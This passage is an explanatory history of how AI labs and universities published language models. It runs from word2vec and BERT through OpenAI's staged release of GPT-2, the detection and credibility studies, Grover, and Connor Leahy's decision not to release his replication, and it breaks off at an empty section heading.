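# How universities and companies came to publish risky language models differently

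## How language models were shared before 2019

A language model is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to stretches of text. Researchers make one by running a program over a very large body of writing with some of the words hidden, and adjusting it until it guesses the hidden words well. In the design that later became the commonest, the hidden word is always the next one. The probability of a passage is then the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in the light of the words before it:

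$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A language model can write text if a user repeatedly draws a likely next word from it and adds that word to the passage. It can also be used to build systems for other language tasks. In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, listed question answering, summarization and translation among the uses.

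Until February 2019, university and company researchers shared language models in much the same way. They published a paper, usually with the code and often with the trained model, for anyone to download. Then OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and this shared practice began to break down. How common the practice had been matters for judging later decisions, because withholding a model looks like a breach only if researchers usually released theirs.

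### What a project produces

A language model project can produce a paper, the code that trained and tested the model, the data it learned from, and the weights. The weights are the numbers, sometimes billions of them, that a model learns in training and that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Anyone with the weights and a short file defining the network's structure can run and alter the model without its maker's involvement. A "model artifact" is any of these products that others can run or build on, meaning all of them except the paper. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public.

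A developer can also keep the weights private. Users then send text through an API (application programming interface) to a model on the developer's computers and get text back. They can use the model but cannot inspect its weights, and the developer can end their access.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research and describes researchers' reasons for sharing a model's weights. A typical AI paper reports an experiment in which the team changes something in the training or the architecture, then compares the resulting model's scores on standard tests with those of similar models. The code is like a biologist's lab notebook, but the most exact description of the thing tested is the model itself, and its weights can be a billion numbers, too many to print in an eight-page paper. Another scientist who downloads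 the model can rerun the tests and check the scores.

Replication, which means building an equivalent model from the published description, offers a similar check but takes much more time and money. Shevlane notes that even with complete code, the training run could take many weeks and thousands of dollars or more, and in those cases colleagues generally expected the authors to upload the weights. The expectation was therefore strongest for large, expensive models, which outsiders would find hardest to rebuild if a developer withheld the weights.

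In the late 2000s, it was normal to publish a language-modelling paper with results on a private dataset and no code, Tomas Mikolov recalls in a TU Delft interview, *Uncovering the pioneering journey of Word2Vec and the state of AI science*. Mikolov, who wrote his doctoral thesis on neural language models at Brno University of Technology, says he asked several researchers for their data and got nothing. He says some people cheated, for instance by tuning their models on the test set, and nobody could catch them. In 2010 he put his own code online, along with a small public dataset for comparing models. By his account, his improvements were so large that hardly anyone believed them, and a number of people wrote to him, mistakenly thinking they had found the bug. This is Mikolov's own account of being proved right, and he gives sharing much of the credit for the field's revival, but it does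 show that a release let strangers look for errors in a result.

### Papers, preprints and citations

A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers release, when and to whom. In AI, conferences shaped this norm more than journals did. Authors sent short papers to large general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR) or to specialist ones on language, and reviewers judged them on scientific merit. Many authors also posted a preprint, a public version that could appear before review was finished, and the conferences tolerated this. Accepted papers counted towards jobs and promotions at both universities and company laboratories. Reviewers viewed a link to code favourably, and anyone who built on a release would cite it.

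Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023) found in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* that, among NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2021, the median paper with code had at least as many citations as the median paper without code in every year. The top 1% most cited papers from 2016 to 2020 came with code. This is a correlation, and strong groups may be more willing to release their code. Still, an ambitious researcher who noticed this pattern would have seen little reason to withhold anything or delay its release.

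### Models released from 2013 to 2018

In January 2013 Mikolov, by then at Google, and three colleagues described the method that became known as word2vec, the best-known release of the period. It turns each word into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Word2vec is not a full language model, because Mikolov kept the part that learns about words and dropped the part that predicts text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) used nearly 20,000 analogy questions of this sort to compare word2vec with vectors that earlier teams had put online, some on pages at Stanford and Brno. One version of word2vec got 53.3% right, compared with 12.3% for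 the best vectors from any other team. The other teams' vectors were shorter, so the gap does not measure the method alone. The comparison required nothing from those teams except files they had already published.

Google at first would not let Mikolov release the code, which it saw as a competitive advantage. The paper went unnoticed for six months, he told TU Delft, and senior people advised him to stop asking. Others higher up in Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, found a way past the refusal, and the release was approved around August 2013. Interest then "skyrocketed". The team also published more than 1.4 million vectors trained on over 100 billion words.

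Three years later, the same company was routinely releasing whole language models. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, all at Google Brain, lowered the best single-model perplexity on a standard benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each word, and a score of 30 is equivalent to choosing among 30 equally likely words. At the end of the abstract, the researchers say they are releasing the models for the community "to study and improve upon".

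In 2018 two releases made trained models nearly indispensable to other researchers. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and the University of Washington, represents each word with vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) reported that adding these vectors to existing systems improved every task tested, cutting errors by up to 20% in relative terms. In October, Google AI Language introduced BERT in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Others could adapt this general model to a new task by adding a single output layer and training it a little further, a step known as fine-tuning. BERT set records on eleven language tasks. Google published the full model, and according to EFF, it had set off "massive waves" of further research within half a year.

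Three of these four releases came from Google, so companies as well as universities were sharing models at the start. Company laboratories had hired academics and let them go on behaving like academics. Shevlane says he has no strong answer for why the companies paid for this. One of his guesses is that they were waiting for AI to become commercially valuable, and would become less academic when it did. The word2vec episode fits that guess rather well, because the researcher pushed to publish and the company at first wanted to keep an advantage.

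### An arrangement with rules

Shevlane treats openness of this kind as a form of control, though it can look like the absence of any. He borrows the term "knowledge-control regime" from Stephen Hilgartner, who studied the Human Genome Project. Such a regime is a set of rules or customs that determines who may see, use and share knowledge. Examples include patents, military classification and the confidentiality between therapist and patient. Each regime assigns entitlements and burdens. For example, if one scientist has a right to see the data behind an experiment, the scientists who ran it have a duty to supply the data.

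Shevlane finds two such regimes at the centre of AI research. The first is conference publication, under which the ideas in a paper belong to everyone. Authors can demand a citation, but they cannot stop anyone from using the work unless they turn to another regime, such as patents, as company laboratories sometimes did. The second is the informal custom of uploading code and models to sites such as GitHub when the paper comes out.

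The field's publishing customs included no particular consideration of harm to society. Reviewers asked whether a model performed as its authors claimed and whether they had cited the right papers. Researchers therefore released AI systems with what Shevlane calls "diplomatic immunity", as scientific objects rather than machines that strangers could run. This difference hardly matters in most sciences, where a paper might include photographs of a new beetle but not the beetle itself. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, however, has the working model. Shevlane's account also implies that a single laboratory could decide what it released but could not change these customs alone, because the whole field shared them.

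### How far the norm reached

Researchers were strongly expected to share their work. When the publisher of *Nature* announced a closed-access journal on machine intelligence in 2018, the community reacted with open hostility. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites that backlash as a sign of the norm, but adds that few researchers or laboratories always published fully runnable systems. Many papers came without the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication. Researchers already chose what to release, when, and to whom, mostly for practical and commercial reasons.

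*Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 36,679 papers from ten leading conferences between 2010 and 2019 and found code for 20.5% of them. The share rose from about 5% to about 35% over the decade. At ACL, the main conference on language, it passed 50% in 2018. Of the links collected, 8.1% no longer worked.

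Zhou and colleagues report higher figures for NeurIPS, rising from 27.6% in 2016 to more than 60% from 2019, compared with Lin's team's figure of over 40% for 2019. Differences in method probably account for much of the gap. Zhou's team looked for any GitHub link in a paper and, if there was none, searched for the title in an online index, while Lin's team trained a classifier to separate links to the authors' own code from links to other people's. Both teams found a steep rise, and Zhou's team connects the sharpest part, between 2018 and 2019, with a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The norm was therefore still spreading when OpenAI departed from it.

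Neither team counted released model weights. In a later sample of language-research papers, *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) found that more than 30% had not released the promised artifacts. Sharing before 2019 is best understood as an expectation that researchers usually met for the most prominent models but often did not meet for ordinary papers.

### Two texts that questioned the default

In February 2018, 26 authors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and EFF questioned whether it was safe to expect researchers to publish everything. Their paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), drew on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier and focused on deliberate harm, such as automated hacking, tailored email fraud and mass disinformation. They argued that AI is "dual-use", meaning that the same system can serve good and bad ends, and that publishing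 everything also gave attackers better tools. They urged researchers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they worked on and how they shared it, and to learn from computer security, where people who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish.

On publication itself they offered questions to study and no policy. Might it be right to withhold some findings, or merely to delay them? They sketched several arrangements:

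- Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, at least in sensitive areas such as digital security.
- Under "central access licensing", a provider would let customers use a capability remotely without sharing the code. It could limit the speed of use and forbid harmful uses in its terms. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 later worked much like this.
- Researchers could share the most hazardous capabilities only with organisations that met set criteria, for instance on information security.

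The paper acknowledged that central access shuts out well-meaning researchers along with criminals, and that attackers may be able to reconstruct a model by querying it often enough. Central access also concentrates power in the provider, which some people at the workshop considered the biggest threat from AI. The paper also said that limits on the spread of code were unlikely to succeed fully on their own, given imperfect compliance and espionage.

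Brundage and colleagues also wrote that concerns about misuse should not become an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is competition, and that anyone who rethinks openness should state the reasons publicly so that others can judge them. This standard is hard to apply from outside, because companies that fear misuse and companies that fear their rivals will both keep the weights private, and both can cite safety.

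The other text, OpenAI's 2018 Charter, was shorter and came from a single laboratory. In it OpenAI, then a non-profit, set out its principles for pursuing artificial general intelligence, its term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to provide public goods, which at that time included publishing most of its AI research. In the same sentence, it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of principles by the company's chief executive, has no counterpart to that sentence.

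The Charter went further than the Oxford group had in forecasting the laboratory's own conduct. It was also vaguer, and did not specify which results would count as dangerous, who would decide, or whether a withheld result would ever be published. OpenAI had to settle those questions in practice the following February, when it had GPT-2 to release.

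## GPT-2's staged release and the argument over it

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of coherent prose. When staff gave it two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news story featuring an evolutionary biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. Results this good often took several tries. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI had trained the model simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 worked much like earlier models but was larger. Its full version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), compared with 117 million for OpenAI's first GPT and 345 million for BERT.

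OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, the code for generating text with it, and a paper. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

### How OpenAI decided

Shevlane interviewed several OpenAI staff about the decision, including a senior member he calls Cameron and a member of the policy team he calls Robin. Cameron recalls that colleagues spent 2018 trying out the model and asking whether "deep fakes for text" were a concern. Some told him not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Another interviewee mentioned the false stories that had spread on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections. The model kept improving with training. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it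 in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples for his colleagues, noting which had come out on the first attempt, and people began to "freak out a lot more".

Staff also wanted to make a symbolic break. Cameron describes the thinking as "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" He expected models to improve quickly and publishing customs to change slowly, so he wanted to start while caution still looked like "a big joke", years before it became necessary. He says staff knew the reaction would be unpleasant.

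In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a related design, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that others were about to describe the same ability and would release their models in the usual way. "We should try and frame this," he recalls thinking. There was also a practical reason to go first, since withholding a model delays nothing once people can download an equivalent.

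Cameron gave this account about a year after the event and had a stake in how the decision looked. Still, he volunteered that OpenAI watched a competitor's timing and wanted to shape the public discussion, details he would have left out if he were trying to make the decision look purely cautious. Critics who suspected OpenAI of seeking attention were therefore partly right, though Cameron said the attention was meant to change how the field published.

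### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it released a larger model and began calling its approach "staged release", in which the developer publishes a small version, watches how people use it, studies the risks, and uses the findings to decide when to publish a larger one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the episode, lists four releases.

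| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Earlier label | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample texts from all four models, a simple detector, part of the training data |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | Template contract for sharing models, first version of the report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, final report |

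Sources from 2019 use both sets of labels for the same models. The February model was about 8% of the full size, the May model about a quarter and the August model half.

Shevlane reads staged release as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people learn a technology's effects on society only after it has spread too widely to recall. OpenAI tried to learn about those effects sooner and slow the technology's spread. Staged release works only if people can partly predict from the small model what the large one will do, and if nobody else publishes an equivalent in the meantime.

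OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Robin told Shevlane that staff had worried beforehand about surveillance but had thought less about people using CLIP to steer image generators. People did use it that way, and OpenAI took this into account in its later thinking. A staged release can thus reveal uses that the developer did not expect.

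### Why a warning sounded like a boast

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction one day after the announcement. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, reported that academic language researchers were mostly hostile. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI's only possible reason for keeping it secret was to generate hype.

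The first complaint had some basis. On one standard test, GPT-2's perplexity was only 0.8 lower than the previous record, and a researcher mocked the announcement on Twitter: "So it's dangerous now." Another wrote that the work was "straight down the middle" of mainstream language research. Howard agreed that GPT-2 was not a real algorithmic leap, since it was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months earlier. But every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it, and he argued that the hard part of technology is often showing that something can be done. Both sides could be right, because the researchers were judging the novelty of the method, while OpenAI was worried about what strangers could do with the text it produced.

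Shevlane explains the charge of hype as a result of staged release, which requires a laboratory to point to a risky ability that other people do not yet have. Researchers earn credit for powerful new abilities, so a laboratory that gives such a warning is also claiming a breakthrough. University researchers were already sensitive about this because they thought that company laboratories marketed their papers better and collected more citations than they deserved.

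OpenAI's handling of the press made the argument worse. It had let a few journalists try the full model before other researchers could, and EFF complained of headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse." One researcher wrote that OpenAI was right to withhold the model but had explained itself to the wrong audience. Many in the field also feared that exaggerated claims would lead to disappointment and then a loss of funding. OpenAI was raising capital in 2019 as it moved away from non-profit status, so there was some reason to suspect its motives.

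In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), the law professor Rebecca Crootof recounts that some critics suggested OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI". Like Brundage and colleagues, she worries that safety can serve as a pretext, and she wants laboratories to give their reasons for withholding a system. If they also explain what it can do, outsiders can weigh its commercial and security benefits against the credibility of the stated concerns. In February, OpenAI gave only part of this explanation. It showed samples of the model's writing, but EFF, which wanted a rigorous assessment of the risks, found only a bullet-point list of general ones.

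OpenAI also discussed a narrower range of risks because it needed to name an ability that was new in GPT-2. Shevlane points out that language models can help a government monitor what people write, but existing models such as BERT were already about as good at the tasks this requires. Withholding GPT-2 would have made no clear difference to such monitoring, so OpenAI talked about generating text.

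### What a delay could achieve

OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer-security term for holding back news of a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF rejected the comparison because there was no maker to notify and no fix to wait for, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the rest. Howard found the comparison more persuasive, because he did not want AI researchers to treat as normal the equivalent of "zero-day" attacks, which give people no time to prepare.

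The comparison fails in one respect, because a software fix removes the flaw, but no company can stop readers from believing a convincing story. Delay therefore helps only if people use the time, for example to build detectors or warn the public. EFF's complaint about the missing plan became somewhat weaker in May, when OpenAI committed to gradual release, although it still set no fixed dates.

Critics also thought that copying would make the delay pointless. Howard estimated that renting enough computing power to train a copy, 80 graphics processors for a month, would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A team could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for around $20,000 and train the model in ten months. He expected a copy to take another organisation at least a couple of months, which would leave some time to prepare. But he thought the most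 likely serious misuser was a foreign government trying to influence an election. A government could easily pay for a copy, while a small organisation that wanted to study or counter the model might not be able to.

Solaiman and colleagues later conceded much of this. They expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills and resources, so it gave the least protection against the attackers Howard feared most.

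Other critics said that withholding the model hurt defensive research. Vanya Cohen, one of two Brown University graduates who had built an open copy of GPT-2, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text they had generated. Withholding them, he said, therefore slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

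OpenAI's own tests partly contradict him. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words and is not designed to write text, and consistently beat a detector made from a GPT-2 model of similar capacity. OpenAI had published sample texts from all four models in May, so outsiders could train detectors on the full model's writing without its weights. But they could not fine-tune the full model, as an attacker might, and check whether their detectors still worked. This mattered because fine-tuning on Amazon reviews cut the accuracy of one OpenAI detector to 76%.

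Several researchers told Shevlane that the community finds out what a model can do by letting many people probe it. A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed, but said that by the time such probing has shown that people can misuse a model, "it's too late". Crootof similarly argues that a laboratory can always release a model later but cannot take one back, though she adds that anyone who followed this reasoning strictly would never publish anything.

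The defenders' main argument was that staged release would set a precedent for later research, even if GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people who one day build artificial general intelligence will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. If none existed, he said, OpenAI would have to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

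The rehearsal argument is hard to refute, because a harmless model is as useful for practice as a harmful one. But if a laboratory practises with loud public warnings about a model that turns out to do little harm, people may be slower to believe its next warning.

### Who could study the full model

EFF had asked OpenAI to give academic researchers the full model. OpenAI chose four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

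OpenAI's standard contract limited each partner to an approved, non-commercial project and barred it from passing the model on. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and share any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

Everyone else had to wait for the public releases, and Shevlane thinks this weakened the whole effort. The wait deprived OpenAI of help it needed. In April, a colleague had alarmed Cameron by pointing out how little research they had to base their decisions on. The wait also gave some people who wanted to study GPT-2 a reason to build their own.

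Robin defended the mix of partners, saying that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use such a model to topple a government in East Africa, while disinformation experts understood this. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that negotiating each agreement separately took a lot of work. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models, but noted that every additional partner makes a leak more likely.

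### Whether readers believed it

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell gave GPT-2 the first paragraph or two of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

A person had selected these outputs to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so they were not typical. In a test of this kind described by Solaiman and colleagues, each model wrote 20 continuations, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real articles. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of what a person can do by selecting from GPT-2's outputs than of what a program could do by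 posting articles that no one has checked.

Kreps and McCain then ran a second study without selecting samples by hand. A script removed texts with obvious defects, such as stray advertisements, and readers rated the rest for clarity, accuracy and believability. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported combined scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full one. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

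The full model scored only slightly higher than the one released in August, and OpenAI treated that small gap as a reason to release it. By the same reasoning, the August release mattered more, because it gave the public a model that was almost as convincing.

### Whether software could catch it

In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. The detector it released in November was about 95% accurate on text from the full model.

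A calculation shows why 95% accuracy is too low. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so only about one in six flagged posts is machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flagged posts would be machine-written.

How easily generated text can be detected also depends on the settings used to produce it. One common setting limits the model to the 40 most likely candidates for each word. OpenAI's simplest detector distinguished the full model's text from human text with 93% accuracy under this setting, but only 74% without this limit. People, by contrast, found text produced under the restricted setting harder to spot in an experiment that Solaiman and colleagues cite. An attacker can therefore choose settings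 according to whether people or software will be checking. Software also had more difficulty with short texts.

Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. They had each version complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and then continue from the last sentence of its own output. The outputs mostly matched the ideology each version was trained on, though the white supremacist version at one point produced a call for the destruction of Christianity before returning to the subject of Islam.

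An existing detector missed most of these texts but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. An expert therefore has good reason to suspect an account if the detector flags even 1% or 2% of its posts. The study shows that GPT-2 could produce propaganda, but not whether any extremist group wanted to use it.

### Misuse and the November release

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Staff saw people discussing misuse, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and staff attributed their interest to the February announcement's press coverage, which critics disliked.

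On 5 November, OpenAI released the full model and wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Some people had talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money), but staff had found no code or documentation for doing so. However, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that more skilled criminal groups and governments are much harder to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

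The lack of known misuse could mean that caution had worked or that the danger had been small. The 774-million-parameter model had been public for 11 weeks, and readers found its text nearly as credible as the full model's. This suggests the short-term danger was small, at least from the unskilled attackers whom OpenAI could observe.

Other laboratories had released larger language models since August, and Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of models like GPT-2 also contributed to OpenAI's decision. Officially, OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan so that the field would have a complete test case of a staged release.

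### The Partnership on AI's work on publication

Delaying a model's release achieves little if other laboratories do not cooperate. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations difficult because they involved secret systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better channels between organisations for discussing unpublished work.

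The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include civil-society groups and companies, including OpenAI, was the obvious place for such talks. In March 2019, it and OpenAI held a dinner at which researchers and company managers discussed whether laboratories should check papers for possible misuse before publishing them. The guests did not agree, but one who had recently designed the review process at a major company laboratory left keen to look into adding such a check.

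In June, OpenAI and the Partnership began a longer project on publication norms. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, called GPT-2's staged release "a useful experiment" because the debate had shown how many details such decisions involve. His staff wrote questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing, such as why they might regret the decision a year later. A white paper followed, with six recommendations for individual researchers, research managers, and conferences and journals.

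The Partnership on AI also set out alternatives to publishing everything at once. Researchers can publish in stages, announce a release date in advance, or wait until safeguards are ready or a particular event occurs, such as a rival coming close to the same result. They can also share a model only with people who ask for access, though someone then has to check who those people are. The Partnership hoped these measures would gain time and make misuse harder, but did not expect them to prevent it permanently.

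The Partnership cannot compel its members to follow such advice, and its staff listed ways uncoordinated caution could go wrong. A company might use "responsible publication" as a cover for protecting its intellectual property. A competitor might launch a similar system while a careful laboratory was still working on safeguards. A student might reconstruct a withheld system from the parts its makers had thought safe to publish.

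## The researchers who rebuilt GPT-2, and what they did with it

In June 2019, less than four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, an undergraduate in Munich wrote that he had rebuilt the full model. A university laboratory, two students at Brown University and several companies also trained models of about that size or larger that year. Each had to decide whether to publish the weights, and staged release depended on all of them waiting.

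### Code, text and computing power

Rebuilding a model takes code, data and computing power. Connor Leahy, the Munich student, told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published in February was "basically 80% of what you need". He wrote the rest, mainly the code for loading the data and training the network.

OpenAI kept its training text private but had explained that it came from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted up. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they followed this method at Brown. They took links with more than three upvotes from a public archive of Reddit and removed Wikipedia pages, because standard tests draw on Wikipedia. They then kept only English text and discarded near-duplicates and very short pages. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's. They published the collection as OpenWebText, and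 in 2023 people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Computing power cost the most. Shevlane puts the price at $25,000 to $50,000 from a cloud provider. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) report what they spent on Grover, a model the same size as GPT-2. They ran 256 processor cores for two weeks at $0.30 per core-hour, which comes to about $25,000, and spent another $10,000 on collecting text. The Brown team estimated $50,000 for a model trained with its code, though Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

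These figures leave out failed attempts. Gokaslan and his partner, Vanya Cohen, used about $500,000 worth of computing to train ten models, and the first was the best. Training has since become far cheaper, at least for the smallest GPT-2. In May 2024, Willison (2024) linked to instructions for training it in 90 minutes for about $20.

Google gave the students this computing for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme, which lends researchers the company's AI chips, called TPUs. Leahy's borrowed machines had too little memory, so he had more or less given up when the programme's staff emailed to ask for feedback. He mentioned what he was building and what it would need, and they offered him a far larger system. He valued the computing he used at about $43,000. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he put his own spending at €600 to €800 and his time at about 200 hours.

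Leahy guessed that somebody at Google found the project funny. Gokaslan suggested a commercial motive, which Shevlane finds more convincing. Code for training a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip, and for a while it was much easier to train a GPT-2 on Google's chips, called TPUs, than on those of its rival NVIDIA. Every paper that used TPUs therefore advertised them, and companies that wanted to build on the work would have to rent them. But the head of the programme asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, because he did not want headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

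NVIDIA responded in August with Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. It published the training code, which helps to sell its chips, but decided not to release the weights. Cameron, at OpenAI, attributed that decision to fear of bad publicity. Gokaslan thought that a high-school student with enough money could now train such a model.

### Grover, a fake-news generator built for defence

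The Grover team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, started work in April 2019 and published in late May. Grover used GPT-2's architecture but was trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles, with the headline, author, date and website labelled separately. A user could therefore supply a headline linking vaccines to autism, name a newspaper, and get a matching article. Paid raters scored articles for trustworthiness out of 3, giving propaganda written by people an average of 2.19 and Grover's versions 2.42. Grover's imitations of reputable news scored lower than the originals.

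The team had built a generator arguably better suited to disinformation than GPT-2. It published the training code, the two smaller generators, and detectors of every size, but gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked for it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author and a doctoral student, objected that OpenAI had kept the full GPT-2 from people who wanted to study defences. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," he told Shevlane.

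His evidence was that Grover was the best detector of its own writing. After training on 5,000 of its articles, a detector made from the largest Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best detector made from another model. However, this detector began as an earlier snapshot of the same training run that produced the generator. A platform would rarely have a model so close to an attacker's private one, or 5,000 examples of its output. With only 16 to 256 examples, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, but adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to around 78%. Zellers and colleagues also report that Grover recognised 96% of news articles from the full GPT-2, so some of its skill carried over to a different model. These numbers seem a poor reason to dismiss the defensive case, but the improvement from adding the smaller Grover's articles suggests that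 publishing the smaller generators already provided part of the benefit.

Zellers vetted applicants lightly. He searched for each person's name online and told Shevlane that it "maybe also helps" to have an educational address. By the time he wrote *Why We Released Grover* for The Gradient, he had shared the largest model with over 30 research teams. He called the procedure far from ideal because it took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules alone. He suggested that reviewers might study a smaller model's code and then vote on whether to publish the full weights.

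He was not personally worried about Grover, but he held back the largest model partly because other language researchers saw such models as dangerous, and publishing it at once might "rub people the wrong way". In September, with other large models already public, the team released it to everyone.

### Leahy's change of mind

Leahy assumed OpenAI was hoarding GPT-2 out of greed, and the secrecy made copying it more attractive. "It was much cooler to do something scary," he told Shevlane. On 6 June he announced that he would publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

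Leahy also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark and some of GPT-2's developers. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had published, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still meant to publish.

Buck Shlegeris changed his mind. Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely, and he told Leahy that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm. What mattered was whether researchers would learn to respect one another's requests for caution before somebody built a system that was truly dangerous. Leahy did not want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break such a norm. On 13 June, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (Leahy, 2019), he announced that he would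 keep the model private. OpenAI's argument about precedent had persuaded him where its argument about misuse had not. (He later helped to found EleutherAI, a group that builds open models.)

Leahy gave up little by withholding his model. In *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019), he reported that its perplexity (lower is better) on a set of Wikipedia articles was 43.79, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2, and on another standard test 109.47, compared with 8.63. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his training settings differed, and errors in his tests had hidden the gap until OpenAI helped him measure it. He doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld it because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because releasing it would undercut his message. His code was already public, along with a working model slightly larger than the biggest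 GPT-2 then available.

Leahy's failure suggests that OpenAI gained something by keeping its training code private. The published method was not enough for a capable beginner to get the same result on the first attempt, although Zellers thought Leahy could have come much closer with more data and another month.

### Companies that waited

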